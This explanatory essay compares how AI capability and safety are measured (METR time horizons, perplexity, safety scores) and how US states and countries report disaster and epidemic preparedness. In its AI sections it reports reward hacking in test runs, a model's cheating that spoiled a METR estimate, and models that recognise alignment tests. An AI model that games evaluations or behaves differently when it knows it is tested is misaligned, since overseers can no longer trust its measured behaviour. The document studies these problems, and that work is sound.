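METR's time horizon, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, avoids the need for overlapping models by measuring each task's difficulty by how long it takes people. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the human time. (For times of one hour and four hours, this mean is two hours.) For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks. The model then attempts each task six times, and people review the runs that seem to involve reward hacking.

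METR next fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. With h for the 50% horizon and t for a task's human time, the curve has this form:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

This equation is nearly the same as Epoch AI's, but it uses the logarithm of human time instead of the estimated difficulty. Each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success by β. The horizon is the task length at which the predicted probability of success is 50%.

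If a model succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks and β is 0.6, its 50% horizon is about 12.7 hours and its 80% horizon on the same curve is about 2.6 hours. A reader could easily mistake these two figures for results from different models, so anyone comparing two organisations' horizons has to check that both used the same success rate.

The method assumes that tasks which take people longer are also harder for models, which is only roughly true. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that the model always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. Evidently, much of what makes a task hard for GPT-5 is not reflected in how long it takes people.

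#### Two revisions in 2026

METR changed its estimates twice in early 2026, and neither change had anything to do with the models.

In January METR introduced a larger collection of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the time horizon had doubled every 109 days since 2024 on the old collection, and every 89 days on the new one. Over a year, that is the difference between growth by a factor of about 10 and growth by a factor of about 17. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It considers the new collection better, but accepts that the quantity being estimated has changed a little.

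In March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a statistical fit away from extreme values. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports an effect of up to 20% on recent models.

In the example above, a modest change in the curve can have that effect. If the model still succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks but β is 0.55 instead of 0.6, its horizon is about 16 hours instead of 12.7. Correcting the slope from 0.55 to 0.6 would cut the horizon by a fifth. The same correction would hardly matter for a weaker model whose horizon is close to one hour, because its curve crosses 50% near the tasks on which the data are good. The strongest models therefore have the least certain horizons.

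*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's corrected time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so the results gave little evidence of where its ability ended. METR now labels all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* argues that the intervals are too wide even for older models. Its example is GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose intervals overlap even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and is obviously better. This is a fair warning to people who read the chart, but where both models attempted the same tasks, readers can compare them more precisely, task by task, using METR's published raw data.

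### Are the hours real?

Readers may take a unit such as hours literally. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR bases its human times on a small, biased sample of people and that its tasks are unrealistic. The tasks can be scored automatically and involve no other agents, and few of them penalise mistakes. METR has acknowledged these differences from real work, and says its human times are closer to those of a new employee or freelance contractor than to those of someone who already knows the project.

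In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google on tasks that their own staff gave to models. He estimates that the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests. The time horizons that people extrapolate from benchmarks are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

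By one estimate that Naam cites, an expert who knows the field may work up to ten times as fast as METR's contractors. That would explain part of the gap, leaving a factor of three or four that messier tasks could account for.

If every horizon were 30 times too long, the ranking of models wouldn't change. Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is growing, because the horizon on real work at OpenAI has lengthened much more slowly than the extrapolations predict. If he is right, the benchmark also overstates the speed of progress. But unlike METR's tasks, which are fixed, the work given to models at OpenAI may change as they improve. Staff who trust a better model may give it harder jobs of the same length, so its success rate at that length could stay flat while the model improves.

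The hours can also help readers interpret the more abstract index. When the ECI launched, Epoch AI estimated that five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. The 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would then represent four doublings, or tasks 16 times as long. It would be unwise to apply this conversion to models that score far above those used to derive it, and Naam's complaint is mostly about people who do so.

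### How well a model predicts text

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories compare their base models by how well the models predict text that wasn't in their training data. This comparison doesn't involve tasks or human workers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) dates the proposal to 22 November 2026. A base model is a large language model trained to predict the next token in a huge body of text, before later training turns it into an assistant and teaches it to reason at length.

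The measure is log-perplexity, the average of −ln p over all the tokens in the text, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score 0. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives figures for several of the company's models, and Microsoft added one of its own. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to these typical (geometric mean) probabilities for the correct token:

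| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| A recent OpenAI model | about 0.76 | 47% |

Pachocki associates these seemingly small differences with large changes in ability. At 0.99 a model could hold a fluent conversation, and at 0.91 it could use step-by-step reasoning productively. At about 0.76, OpenAI's model began to solve open mathematics problems that the company had been posing for over a year. He expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

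Pachocki argues for measuring how well models predict text because this measure remains useful as models improve. Most of today's benchmarks would make little sense for GPT-2, and GPT-4 had largely saturated the ones used for GPT-2. He wants developers to agree on common limits based partly on text prediction, so it is important to know whether two laboratories' figures are comparable.

#### OpenAI's own code as the test

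Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that the test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code. Because the code is private, rival models are unlikely to have been trained on it, which is an advantage over public text. But outsiders can't check the result, and code is only one kind of text, so a very good model trained mostly on prose could still score badly.

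The test might also favour OpenAI's own models. If their training data include other parts of the same code base, they have learned the company's coding habits and the names of its internal tools. If OpenAI's models wrote some of the snapshot, later models from the same family may predict it more easily. Either effect would distort a comparison with a rival's models, but not a comparison among OpenAI's own models if it stayed constant across them.

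Microsoft's result shows that two companies can nevertheless make this comparison properly. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran MAI-2 Base on the same text. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported 0.819 and placed the model "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. In his statement, which the AI commentator Zvi reproduces, he calls the figures directly comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer. He also describes Microsoft's access to the test text as a special case and thinks an industry-wide comparison will need other datasets and another unit.

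### From nats per token to bits per byte

A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens. One tokenizer may treat "international" as a single token, while another cuts it in two. Longer tokens are harder to predict, since each one contains more text, but the model has to predict fewer of them. A figure per token reflects how hard each token is to predict, but not how many tokens the model has to predict.

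The solution is to divide by something that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Suppose a text has N tokens and B bytes (in plain English text or code, most characters take up one byte). A model with a log-perplexity of L has a total error of L × N over the whole text. Natural logarithms express this error in units called nats, and dividing by ln 2, which is about 0.693, converts it to bits. Dividing by the number of bytes then gives:

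bits per byte = (L × N) / (ln 2 × B) = L / (0.693 × bytes per token)

This can reverse a ranking:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-perplexity, in nats per token | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Bytes per token | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Bits per byte | 0.330 | 0.309 |

Model A has the lower log-perplexity per token, but Model B predicts the text better. B's tokens are 20% longer, so its log-perplexity could be as high as 0.96 per token and B would still match A.

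The result can be converted into a compressed file size, because a model that predicts data well can also be used to compress it well. With an ideal coding scheme, Model A could shrink a file of one million bytes to about 41,200 bytes, and Model B could shrink it to about 38,600.

In *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, Taylor and McCoy also correct for differences between tokenizers, using their own normalisation. They found that, after this correction, Meta's open-weight model Llama Scout predicted text substantially worse than models that use far fewer parameters at a time.

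The tokenizer may even affect comparisons within OpenAI's own figures. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Zvi mentions a concern that the published graph may not correct for this. If the newer tokenizer fits 5% more code into each token, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91, and the graph would hide some real progress after GPT-4. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI progress, worries that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. Zvi doubts it but doesn't rule it out, and OpenAI admits that it had little held-out text. OpenAI could settle the tokenizer question by publishing the number of bytes per token for each model.

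Bits per byte doesn't make results comparable if the texts differ. A byte of repetitive configuration code is much easier to predict than a byte of poetry, so two laboratories that use their own private texts would still have incomparable figures. They would have to share a text, as OpenAI and Microsoft did, or let one tester measure all the models on the same text. Until then, each company's figures are useful mainly for tracking its own progress, which Zvi considers enough for a start.

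### What prediction misses

Even a perfectly comparable perplexity figure would describe only the base model, because step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Pachocki lists this limit himself, in a passage that Mint's *Explained* quotes.

According to Zvi, the graph shows little difference in perplexity between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Yet Lee gives GPT-4 a time horizon of about 4 minutes, and his figures imply about 6 hours for GPT-5.2, a roughly 90-fold increase. Comparing OpenAI's models by perplexity alone would therefore miss most of their improvement between 2023 and late 2025.

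Pachocki replies that the base model supplies the latent ability and later training draws it out. On this view, GPT-4's base model was already good enough to reason step by step, but OpenAI needed time to learn how to use it. If so, perplexity gives early warning of what a model might do after more work. It would then be useful for deciding when to be careful, but still a bad way to rank finished products. Pachocki proposes limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so he doesn't treat perplexity as sufficient on its own.

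It is also hard to know how much the next improvement would matter. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the lowest possible log-perplexity (the floor) is above zero, and nobody knows how far above. If the floor is 0.60, a model that goes from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of its avoidable error, but if the floor is 0.30, the same step removes only 13%. Pachocki expects progress to look slower and smaller gains to matter more as models approach the floor.

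The link between particular values and particular abilities is weaker evidence than it seems. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which values. Zvi accepts his account of the mathematics results but asks how much of the pattern comes from everything improving at the same time. A limit set at 0.70 would therefore restrict ability to an unknown level.

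Low perplexity doesn't guarantee correct answers either, an objection PYMNTS reports from researchers at Google DeepMind. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* makes the objection formal by proving that, under certain conditions, a model that predicts one sequence accurately and confidently must also get some other sequence wrong despite very low perplexity.

Perplexity can favour the less accurate of two models. Suppose model C answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its answer a probability of 95%, while model D answers 75% correctly and always gives its answer a probability of 75%. C's average log loss is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 3.00, or about 0.64, and D's is 0.75 × 0.29 + 0.25 × 1.39, or about 0.56. D has the better perplexity because C gives its wrong answers too high a probability. D is still the better choice for somebody who needs to know when to distrust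 an answer, but C is better for somebody who only counts correct answers.

### Is there a scale for safety behaviour?

Linking can be applied mathematically to safety tests, since refusal rates and attack success rates lie between 0 and 1, as benchmark scores do. But if a single scale gives each model one capability number and every test has a positive slope, the model with the higher number should do better on every test, apart from chance variation, and anyone can check whether it does.

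Cisco's results break this rule. GPT-5.4 resisted single-prompt attacks far better than Nova 2 Lite did, but multi-turn attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 about three times as often. A single safety score for each model can't reproduce both results. Chance is unlikely to explain the multi-turn gap, which is about seven standard errors if Cisco divided its nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks evenly among the 15 models, giving each more than 450.

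Capability tests produce reversals too, which is why some researchers want four axes. Safety tests have an additional problem, because the same change in behaviour can improve one score and worsen another. A model that becomes readier to refuse will do better on harmful requests and worse on harmless ones. A single axis fitted to both kinds of test might measure only readiness to refuse. The models at the top would then refuse everything, and they would not be the safest in any useful sense. Epoch AI's equation couldn't represent scores that rise on one test and fall on the other, because it allows only positive slopes. Separate axes for needless refusal, resistance to attack and deception would be more accurate, though each would need enough tests that measure the same thing.

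Human working time could be a good unit for measuring how well a model's safeguards resist attack. An evaluator could report how many hours a skilled attacker needs to get past them. If an attacker has a 10% chance of success each day, for example, half of such attackers would succeed within about a week. The figure would depend on the attackers' skill, just as METR's depends on its contractors, so testers would have to use comparable teams. But the unit makes no sense for tendencies, such as how readily a model flatters its users, because no task length describes them. Misbehaviour can also make capability estimates unreliable, as cheating did to METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

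Perplexity fails this test because two products made from one base model would have the same perplexity on OpenAI's measure, even if the developer had trained only one of them to refuse dangerous requests. Low perplexity may still be a reason to test more carefully. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects current methods of auditing models' behaviour to become less effective as models improve, partly because the models will become more aware of being tested.

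METR's *Notes* describe a November 2026 project in which AI agents investigated 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the alignment tests from the capability tests, often because the surroundings looked fake or because they recognised a trap inviting them to misbehave.

Models that recognise when they are being tested would undermine a common scale for behaviour even if behaviour had a single dimension, because linking an old model to a new one requires a test that measures the same thing in both. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 20% of cases designed to tempt it, and a newer one in 5%. If neither knew that it was being tested, the newer model behaves better. If the newer one recognised the test in most cases, the 5% may be very weak evidence of how it behaves outside tests, but a statistical fit would still give it a better score.

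## United States preparedness reports

A common scale is useful only if the organisations reporting on it apply it in the same way. The United States has spent nearly twenty years trying to achieve this for disaster preparedness. All 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories report to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates federal help after disasters and gives out grants to prepare for them. FEMA has changed the reporting rules several times, partly to make the results comparable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has followed the effort since 2005, and for most of that time the states used a shared framework but had no common metric.

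### The first reports

After failures in the response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress passed the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act in October 2006. The act requires FEMA to build a national preparedness system and to assess how much capability the country has, how much it needs, and what resources would close the gap. In this field, a capability is the ability to do a particular job in a disaster, such as finding people in collapsed buildings or providing shelter. The act also requires every state that receives federal preparedness money to report its level of preparedness each year.

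States submitted their first State Preparedness Reports in 2008. In the early years, FEMA asked them to assess only 10 to 15 "priority" capabilities from its list of 37, and it had no common metrics until the 2010 reports. In GAO's *FEMA Has Made Limited Progress* (2010), FEMA officials conceded that the reports contained self-reported data that each state might interpret differently, and that one state's data might not be readily comparable with another's, but they still believed the data were reliable overall.

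The officials told GAO that sending federal employees or contractors to collect and check the data would cost too much. Instead, they introduced an online survey with numerical scores and hoped to validate each state's answers by comparing them with those of other states. This check is weak because, if most states overrate their search and rescue teams, a state that rates its teams accurately will appear to be wrong.

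FEMA had plenty of data. Its staff and contractors counted more than 900 separate reporting requirements and calculated that closing two reporting systems would remove 376 of 988 questions. A working group of 41 federal, state, local and tribal officials met eight times to discuss a simpler arrangement, but FEMA disbanded the group before it had recommended specific cuts to the questions.

In April 2009, GAO reported that FEMA needed quantifiable metrics before it could collect data comparable across levels of government.

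### The reform of 2012

In March 2011 a White House directive on national preparedness called for a consistent method of assessment with clear, objective and quantifiable measures. FEMA responded that September with the National Preparedness Goal, which set out a new list of capabilities. The list now has 32 "core capabilities" in five areas: prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery.

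FEMA began work on the first National Preparedness Report in October 2008 and published it in March 2012. Early drafts used four imagined catastrophes, two natural and two man-made, to work out which capabilities were critical and where they fell short. FEMA's managers told the staff to organise the report by type of mission instead. Unlike a list of missions, a scenario helps to determine how much of each capability is enough, because it gives the number of people who need rescuing. According to *National Preparedness*, GAO's testimony to the Senate (Maurer, 2013), FEMA acknowledged in the first report that in many cases there were no quantitative or qualitative measures of performance.

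The other part of the reform was the Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA). FEMA published the first guide to it in April 2012. States and urban areas that received homeland security money had to complete a THIRA by the end of the year.

FEMA now divides the THIRA into three steps. An earthquake in an imaginary state shows how they work:

1. Identify the threats and hazards of concern. The state chooses an earthquake because one could plausibly happen there and would severely strain its services.
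2. Describe the context. The state decides where and when the earthquake strikes, and estimates that 20,000 people would need emergency shelter.
3. Set capability targets. The state decides that it should be able to shelter 20,000 people within 48 hours and keep them there for 14 days.

In its preparedness report, the state then compares what it can do now with what it has decided it should be able to do.

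FEMA's ten regional offices also had to write THIRAs, which were meant to draw on those of the states and cities. But FEMA needed the first regional THIRAs for its next grant guidance and wanted them by the end of September 2012, three months before the state and local ones were due, so they did not use the local information.

### Why two ratings of 4 could differ

Between 2012 and 2017, every state rated the same list of capabilities from 1 to 5, where 5 was the highest level of preparedness. Even so, the ratings were not comparable. Maurer attributes this to the states setting their own requirements and rating themselves by individual judgement instead of a quantitative standard.

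Suppose state A aims to rescue 5,000 people within three days and state B aims to rescue 200. Each believes it can meet most of its target and rates itself a 4. Anyone reading only the ratings would think the two were equally capable, although A could rescue many times more people. Even if both had the same target and identical rescue teams, A's official might rate the state a 3 and B's official might choose a 4, because no rule converted a number of teams into a rating.

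The national summary could mislead readers in another way. Each state or territory gave every capability five ratings, one each for planning, organisation, equipment, training and exercises. With 56 states and territories (counting the District of Columbia), that made about 280 ratings per capability. FEMA then reported what share of them were low (1 or 2), middling (3) or high (4 or 5). GAO's *National Preparedness* (2020) lists the shares of low ratings for five of the weakest capabilities:

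| Capability | Low ratings in 2013 | Low ratings in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster housing | 56% | 51% |
| Economic recovery | 55% | 43% |
| Cybersecurity | 54% | 46% |
| Natural and cultural resources | 52% | 38% |
| Supply chain security | 42% | 43% |

The 51% for disaster housing is the share of ratings that were low, about 143 of 280, not the share of states that were unprepared. A small territory's five ratings also counted as much as California's.

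GAO describes the changes in these capabilities over the period as small or non-existent. That is fair for supply chains and housing, but the share of low ratings for natural and cultural resources fell by 14 points. The states may have improved, lowered their targets or judged themselves more generously, and the ratings don't show which. GAO repeated FEMA's analysis and got consistent results, but this confirmed only that FEMA had counted the ratings correctly.

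### Standard sentences with blanks

In May 2018, the third edition of FEMA's guide introduced standardised wording for impacts and targets. States now fill in the blanks in sentences that FEMA has written. For hazardous materials, for example, a state sets its target by filling in the number of sites where it will assess, contain and begin cleaning up releases, and how soon after an incident it will do so. It then fills in the same sentence with what it could do today, which is its current capability. Dividing the current capability by the target gives the capability level.

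FEMA also renamed the state report the Stakeholder Preparedness Review and extended the requirement to large urban areas and to tribal nations that receive preparedness grants. Since 2019, these jurisdictions have had to redo the THIRA only every three years, but they still report on their capabilities annually. If a state keeps its targets fixed for those three years, it can compare its percentages with its own earlier ones.

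FEMA's change made the reports more comparable between states, but it interrupted the record of how each state's preparedness changed over time. GAO left the 2018 results out of its comparison with earlier years because the method was different.

FEMA applied the new method to response and recovery first, and extended it to all five areas in 2019. Some of the new targets remained voluntary that year. For example, the *2019 THIRA/SPR Target Reporting Requirements Matrix* lists a target for accepting the credentials of partner organisations as optional, and requires no numerical estimate of progress. One cybersecurity target is based on how often the authorities review and update their arrangements for cyber incidents. A state could meet such a target every year and still be highly vulnerable to attack, because the target measures how often officials do something, not how well it works.

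### One target in two states

FEMA's sentence about hazardous materials is real, but individual states' filings are mostly not public, and the numbers for both states in this table are invented. State A's numbers come from an example GAO uses to illustrate the sentence.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 1 week | 1 week |
| Target | 1,000 sites | 100 sites |
| Current capability | 600 sites | 90 sites |
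| Capability level | 60% | 90% |
| Gap | 400 sites | 10 sites |

The numbers in the third row are comparable because of the standard wording. Each is the number of sites where the state can begin a clean-up within a week, and State A can handle more than six times as many as State B. Before 2018, the two states might have reported only a 3 and a 4.

The capability levels are still not comparable, because each state divided by a different target. B has the higher percentage, but its capability would meet only 9% of A's target, while A's capability is already six times B's target. A is not necessarily better prepared, because it may have a long coast lined with chemical plants, while B may have a few farms and a small refinery. If A's estimate of 1,000 sites is realistic, an earthquake would leave 400 of them unattended.

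A state can also raise its percentage by lowering its target. If A cuts its target from 1,000 sites to 800, its capability level rises from 60% to 75%. To reach 75% without changing the target, it would need enough crews and equipment for another 150 sites.

States also fill in the time allowed, which makes their figures even harder to compare. If B had promised to reach its 90 sites within three days, multiplying by seven-thirds would not reliably show how many it could reach in a week, because its crews might already be fully occupied or might have finished the easiest sites first.

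Estimates of current capability also depend partly on judgement, even when they are numbers. A form on the Washington Military Department's website, possibly a sample rather than a real filing, gives a range of 12,000 to 17,000 for the number of people the state could shelter. The person filling it in chose the lower figure because shelter in rural areas was less reliable. With a target of 20,000 people, the lower figure would give a capability level of 60% and the higher one 85%.

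The numbers are still more useful than the old ratings, because a neighbouring state or FEMA can plan to help with 400 sites but can't plan from a rating of 3. The size of the gap is probably the most valuable result of the reform, because people can use it without knowing whether A or B is "better".

#### Giving everyone the same disaster

FEMA could make the percentages comparable by giving all the states the same scenario. It did something similar for the whole country in the first national THIRA, in 2019. It began with 59 threats and hazards, chose nine scenarios, including a pandemic, and defined 29 standard impacts and 22 numerical targets. FEMA also assumed that it would be dealing with other disasters at the same time, because it almost always is. The scenarios left out later effects such as earthquake aftershocks.

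A single scenario would suit the states less well, because a state far from the sea has no reason to prepare for coastal flooding from a hurricane. It would also defeat part of the purpose of the THIRA, which is to help a community plan for its own risks. CRESA (2022), the THIRA of an emergency services agency in Washington State, explains that communities use their own capability levels to find gaps and decide how to close them. The Minnesota Department of Public Safety uses the results for emergency plans, training, grant strategies and agreements to help neighbours, and none of these uses requires ranking one state against another.

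In *Failures in Preparedness*, emergency management consultant Timothy Riecker compares the assessments to three people's measurements of three houses. One person reports the length and width, another the living area and the third the number of floors. All three may be correct, but nobody can tell from them which house is biggest. Riecker would let communities keep their own targets but also give them outside benchmarks to aim for.

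A simple benchmark could be the number of shelter places per 100,000 residents. If a state of 10 million people has 17,000 places and a state of 1 million has 3,000, the first has 170 per 100,000 and the second has 300. This would correct for population, but not for how likely each state is to need the places.

### Ten states in 2024

GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series* (December 2025) analysed the newer assessments in the 2024 reports of ten states that had recently had major disasters, including Hurricanes Helene and Milton and the Los Angeles wildfires. The reports covered 33 targets related to disaster response.

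The share of these targets that a state said it could fully meet ranged from 12% to 90%. Five of the ten states were below 20%, and three were above 75%. These are some of the capability levels that the states reported for individual targets:

| Target | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending situation reports to leaders and partners | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Restoring power | 20% | 88% | 100% |
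| Providing emergency shelter | 0% | 61% | 100% |
| Search and rescue | 10% | 45% | 100% |
| Shelter, food and water for animals | 0% | 10% | 100% |

The states differed least on the situation reports and much more on rescuing and sheltering people. More states may actually be able to send a report, because it costs less than housing thousands of people. States also have less room to set very different targets for a report than for the number of people they expect to rescue.

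GAO concludes that response capabilities vary widely. Its interviews support this, since officials described rural emergency departments with only one or two employees, who may also have other duties. But the range from 12% to 90% is much weaker evidence, because it depends on how ambitious the states' targets were as well as on their abilities. GAO notes that the states set their own targets and assessed themselves, and that the ten states don't represent all 50.

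The share also gives no partial credit, so a state that reached 95% of every target would have met none of them.

Some states left targets blank, and GAO calculated each state's share of targets met using only the targets for which it had data. A state that met 20 of 33 targets would score 61%, but it would score 87% if it left blank ten of the targets it had missed. GAO doesn't suggest that any state did this deliberately, but a reader would need to know how many targets each state had answered before comparing their shares.

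The public can't make this check because GAO withheld the names of the states. The states' individual assessments are for official use only, which makes sense for documents that list a state's weaknesses. Some local assessments are online, though. For example, a council of governments in central Texas has posted its 49-page THIRA (CTCOG, 2024), which is still marked for official use only.

### Partners who also receive the money

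FEMA treats preparedness as a responsibility it shares with states, cities, businesses and residents. It trains local officials, runs exercises with them and helps them complete their assessments. Its three main preparedness grant programmes awarded almost $15 billion in the financial years 2014 to 2024, and six states told GAO that FEMA grants funded between 42% and 74% of their emergency management staff. Jurisdictions must complete the annual assessment to receive certain grants.

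This gives the people who report two opposite reasons to shade the truth:

- A low rating can support a request for more money. FEMA uses the preparedness system partly to set priorities for its grants, and it encourages jurisdictions to spend them on their largest gaps.
- A high or rising rating can show that earlier grants did some good. FEMA's *National Risk and Capability Assessment* explains that jurisdictions also report how the grants helped them to build or keep their capabilities.

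FEMA has a similar interest in showing improvement. In March 2011, GAO suggested that Congress consider limiting the grants until FEMA had completed a national assessment. Congress then provided $875 million less than the President had requested for 2011, and $1.28 billion less for 2012. A House committee complained that FEMA could not demonstrate how the grants had made the country better prepared.

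GAO's findings suggest that a low rating was not a dependable way to get more money for a particular capability. Jurisdictions decided how to spend most of the grants, and between 2013 and 2018 they put about 87% of $8.3 billion into the areas where their ratings were highest. Recovery received about 1%, or $78 million. About $2.4 million of that went to disaster housing, for which more than half of the ratings were low. The findings don't show that the link to money raised or lowered the ratings themselves.

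GAO heard several ordinary explanations for this. Some jurisdictions needed the money to maintain what they already had or to pay staff. One county official said that without the grant, which helped pay his own salary, the county would have no emergency management department able to do much of what FEMA requires. An official in that position has a strong interest in keeping the grant, but it is not obvious whether a high or low rating would help him more. Many jurisdictions also considered housing a federal responsibility, and FEMA officials pointed out that some of the grants had to be connected to terrorism.

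The high ratings in well-funded areas are equally hard to interpret. The grants may have worked, as GAO believes they did for some capabilities, or officials may have viewed areas more favourably because they had spent money on them. Ratings for mitigation (reducing the damage from future disasters) generally rose each year, even though it received little preparedness money. GAO thinks other FEMA grants may have contributed.

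A proper test would compare ratings before and after a change in the grant money at stake. The cuts of 2011 and 2012 can't be used for this because the states began using the 1-to-5 ratings only in 2012. FEMA could instead check after disasters whether states that depend heavily on grants had overrated themselves more often than other states. It would need a separate measure of how well each state performed, since a second self-assessment could have the same bias.

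The states' position as partners also gave them some influence over how FEMA measured them. In 2009, FEMA tested Cost-to-Capability, its first attempt to study how grants built up capabilities. State officials objected that there was no standard formula for the cost of gaining or maintaining a given level of capability. FEMA was also struggling to find suitable metrics, and it ended the programme in 2010. The states' objection was reasonable, but it meant that grant recipients helped to stop an attempt to measure what the grants achieved.

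### What disasters revealed

State and local officials told GAO that disasters sometimes showed they were less prepared than their self-assessed ratings had indicated. After the hurricanes of 2017 and 2018, some states, including North Carolina, lowered their ratings for disaster housing. North Carolina did so because it could not house everyone who needed immediate help. In Craven County, hundreds of people stayed in emergency shelters after Hurricane Florence while travel trailers meant for them stood empty because of problems coordinating the contractors who had to deliver and prepare the trailers.

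These corrections suggest that the earlier ratings were too optimistic, but not that anyone inflated them for money. A state that has never had to house thousands of people at once may not know what would go wrong. The corrections also make states harder to compare for a while. If two states are equally unprepared and only one has just had a hurricane, that one may report the lower rating because it has learned more about its weaknesses.

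FEMA could check the ratings more systematically against its own disaster reviews. Its policy is to review every major disaster, but by January 2020 it had completed reviews for only 29% of those since January 2017. Reviews for another 43% were pending or under way.

This evidence comes from one country, so it supports only limited conclusions. A shared list of capabilities is not enough to produce comparable levels, since FEMA had the list for years without getting them. It is unclear from this case whether reporting made the states better prepared, because every state had to report, which left no group for comparison, and the grants, disasters and scoring method changed during the same period. A country that could afford independent inspectors, or whose regions faced more similar dangers, might have got comparable results much sooner.

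### The reports today

As of March 2020, FEMA had not implemented GAO's 2011 recommendation to complete a national assessment of the gaps at each level of government and use it to set grant priorities. GAO thought that the new method and the national THIRA might eventually achieve this. It also recommended that FEMA work out what steps would close the gaps, and the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, agreed.

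In *2023 National Preparedness Report*, Riecker criticises that year's edition of the annual National Preparedness Report, which used data from 2022. The edition's four key findings were that disasters were becoming more frequent, severe and costly, that many communities were at high risk, that households were not well prepared and that building codes were not standardised. These findings may all be important, but they describe the dangers and private households more than how much the states can do.

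Comparable figures could soon matter more. In 2025 the President set up a council to review FEMA, ordered a review of the metrics for federal responsibility in disasters, and signalled that he wanted states to take over more of the response. To decide which states could manage with less federal help, the government would need to know how many people each state could rescue, shelter and feed, and how many would probably need that help. The states' reports now include such figures, but each state still estimates its own needs and abilities.

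## Health preparedness scores for the same countries

American states rate their own readiness for disasters, but independent ratings of the same capabilities are rarely available to check them against. Countries' ratings of their own readiness for epidemics can be checked, because governments rate themselves every year, visiting experts have rated most of them, and a group of outside researchers rates nearly all of them. COVID-19 then let researchers see whether countries with better scores suffered less.

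### Who gives the scores

The International Health Regulations are a binding agreement on preventing and controlling the international spread of disease. Each year, the 196 member states must report on their ability to do this, using the States Parties Self-Assessment Annual Reporting tool (SPAR). In Sierra Leone, according to *Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan*, officials responsible for human health, animal health, the environment and security meet for two or three days. Small groups discuss the evidence for each score, and the full group then agrees on the final scores.

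After the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016, the World Health Organization (WHO) added the Joint External Evaluation (JEE) because its advisers wanted more than self-assessment. The JEE is voluntary and starts with a country assessing itself. Foreign experts then visit to examine the evidence with the country's officials. Papua New Guinea's first JEE, described in WHO's *Many hands, one goal* (2026), took five days in August 2026 and included experts from Tonga, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand.

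The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, a non-profit), Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit compile the Global Health Security (GHS) Index from public information, so they don't need governments to cooperate.

| | SPAR | JEE | GHS Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who scores | The government | Visiting experts, with the government | Outside researchers |
| How often | Every year | Every four to five years, if the country agrees | Editions in 2019 and 2021 |
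| What it covers | 15 capacities, such as laboratories and surveillance | 19 technical areas, many of them the same | Similar capacities, plus political and social risks |
| Scale | Levels 1 to 5 | Levels 1 to 5 | 0 to 100 |
| Countries | 184 reported in 2021 | 130 by August 2026 | 195 |

SPAR, JEE and GHS Index results can all be expressed as a score out of 100, but the same score doesn't mean the same thing on each. WHO multiplies SPAR levels by 20, so a country at the lowest level on everything gets 20, whereas the lowest GHS Index score in 2021 was 16. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) lists the different bands used for the GHS Index and for ReadyScore, an average of the 19 JEE areas. A country with 70 points is among the "most prepared" on the index but has "work to do" on ReadyScore.

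### Self-ratings and visiting experts

Countries that rate themselves highly tend to get high ratings from the experts too. *An ecological study on the association between International Health Regulations (IHR) core* compared similar items on the self-assessment and expert evaluation forms and found correlations between 0.51 and 0.79. The experts generally gave lower ratings than the countries gave themselves.

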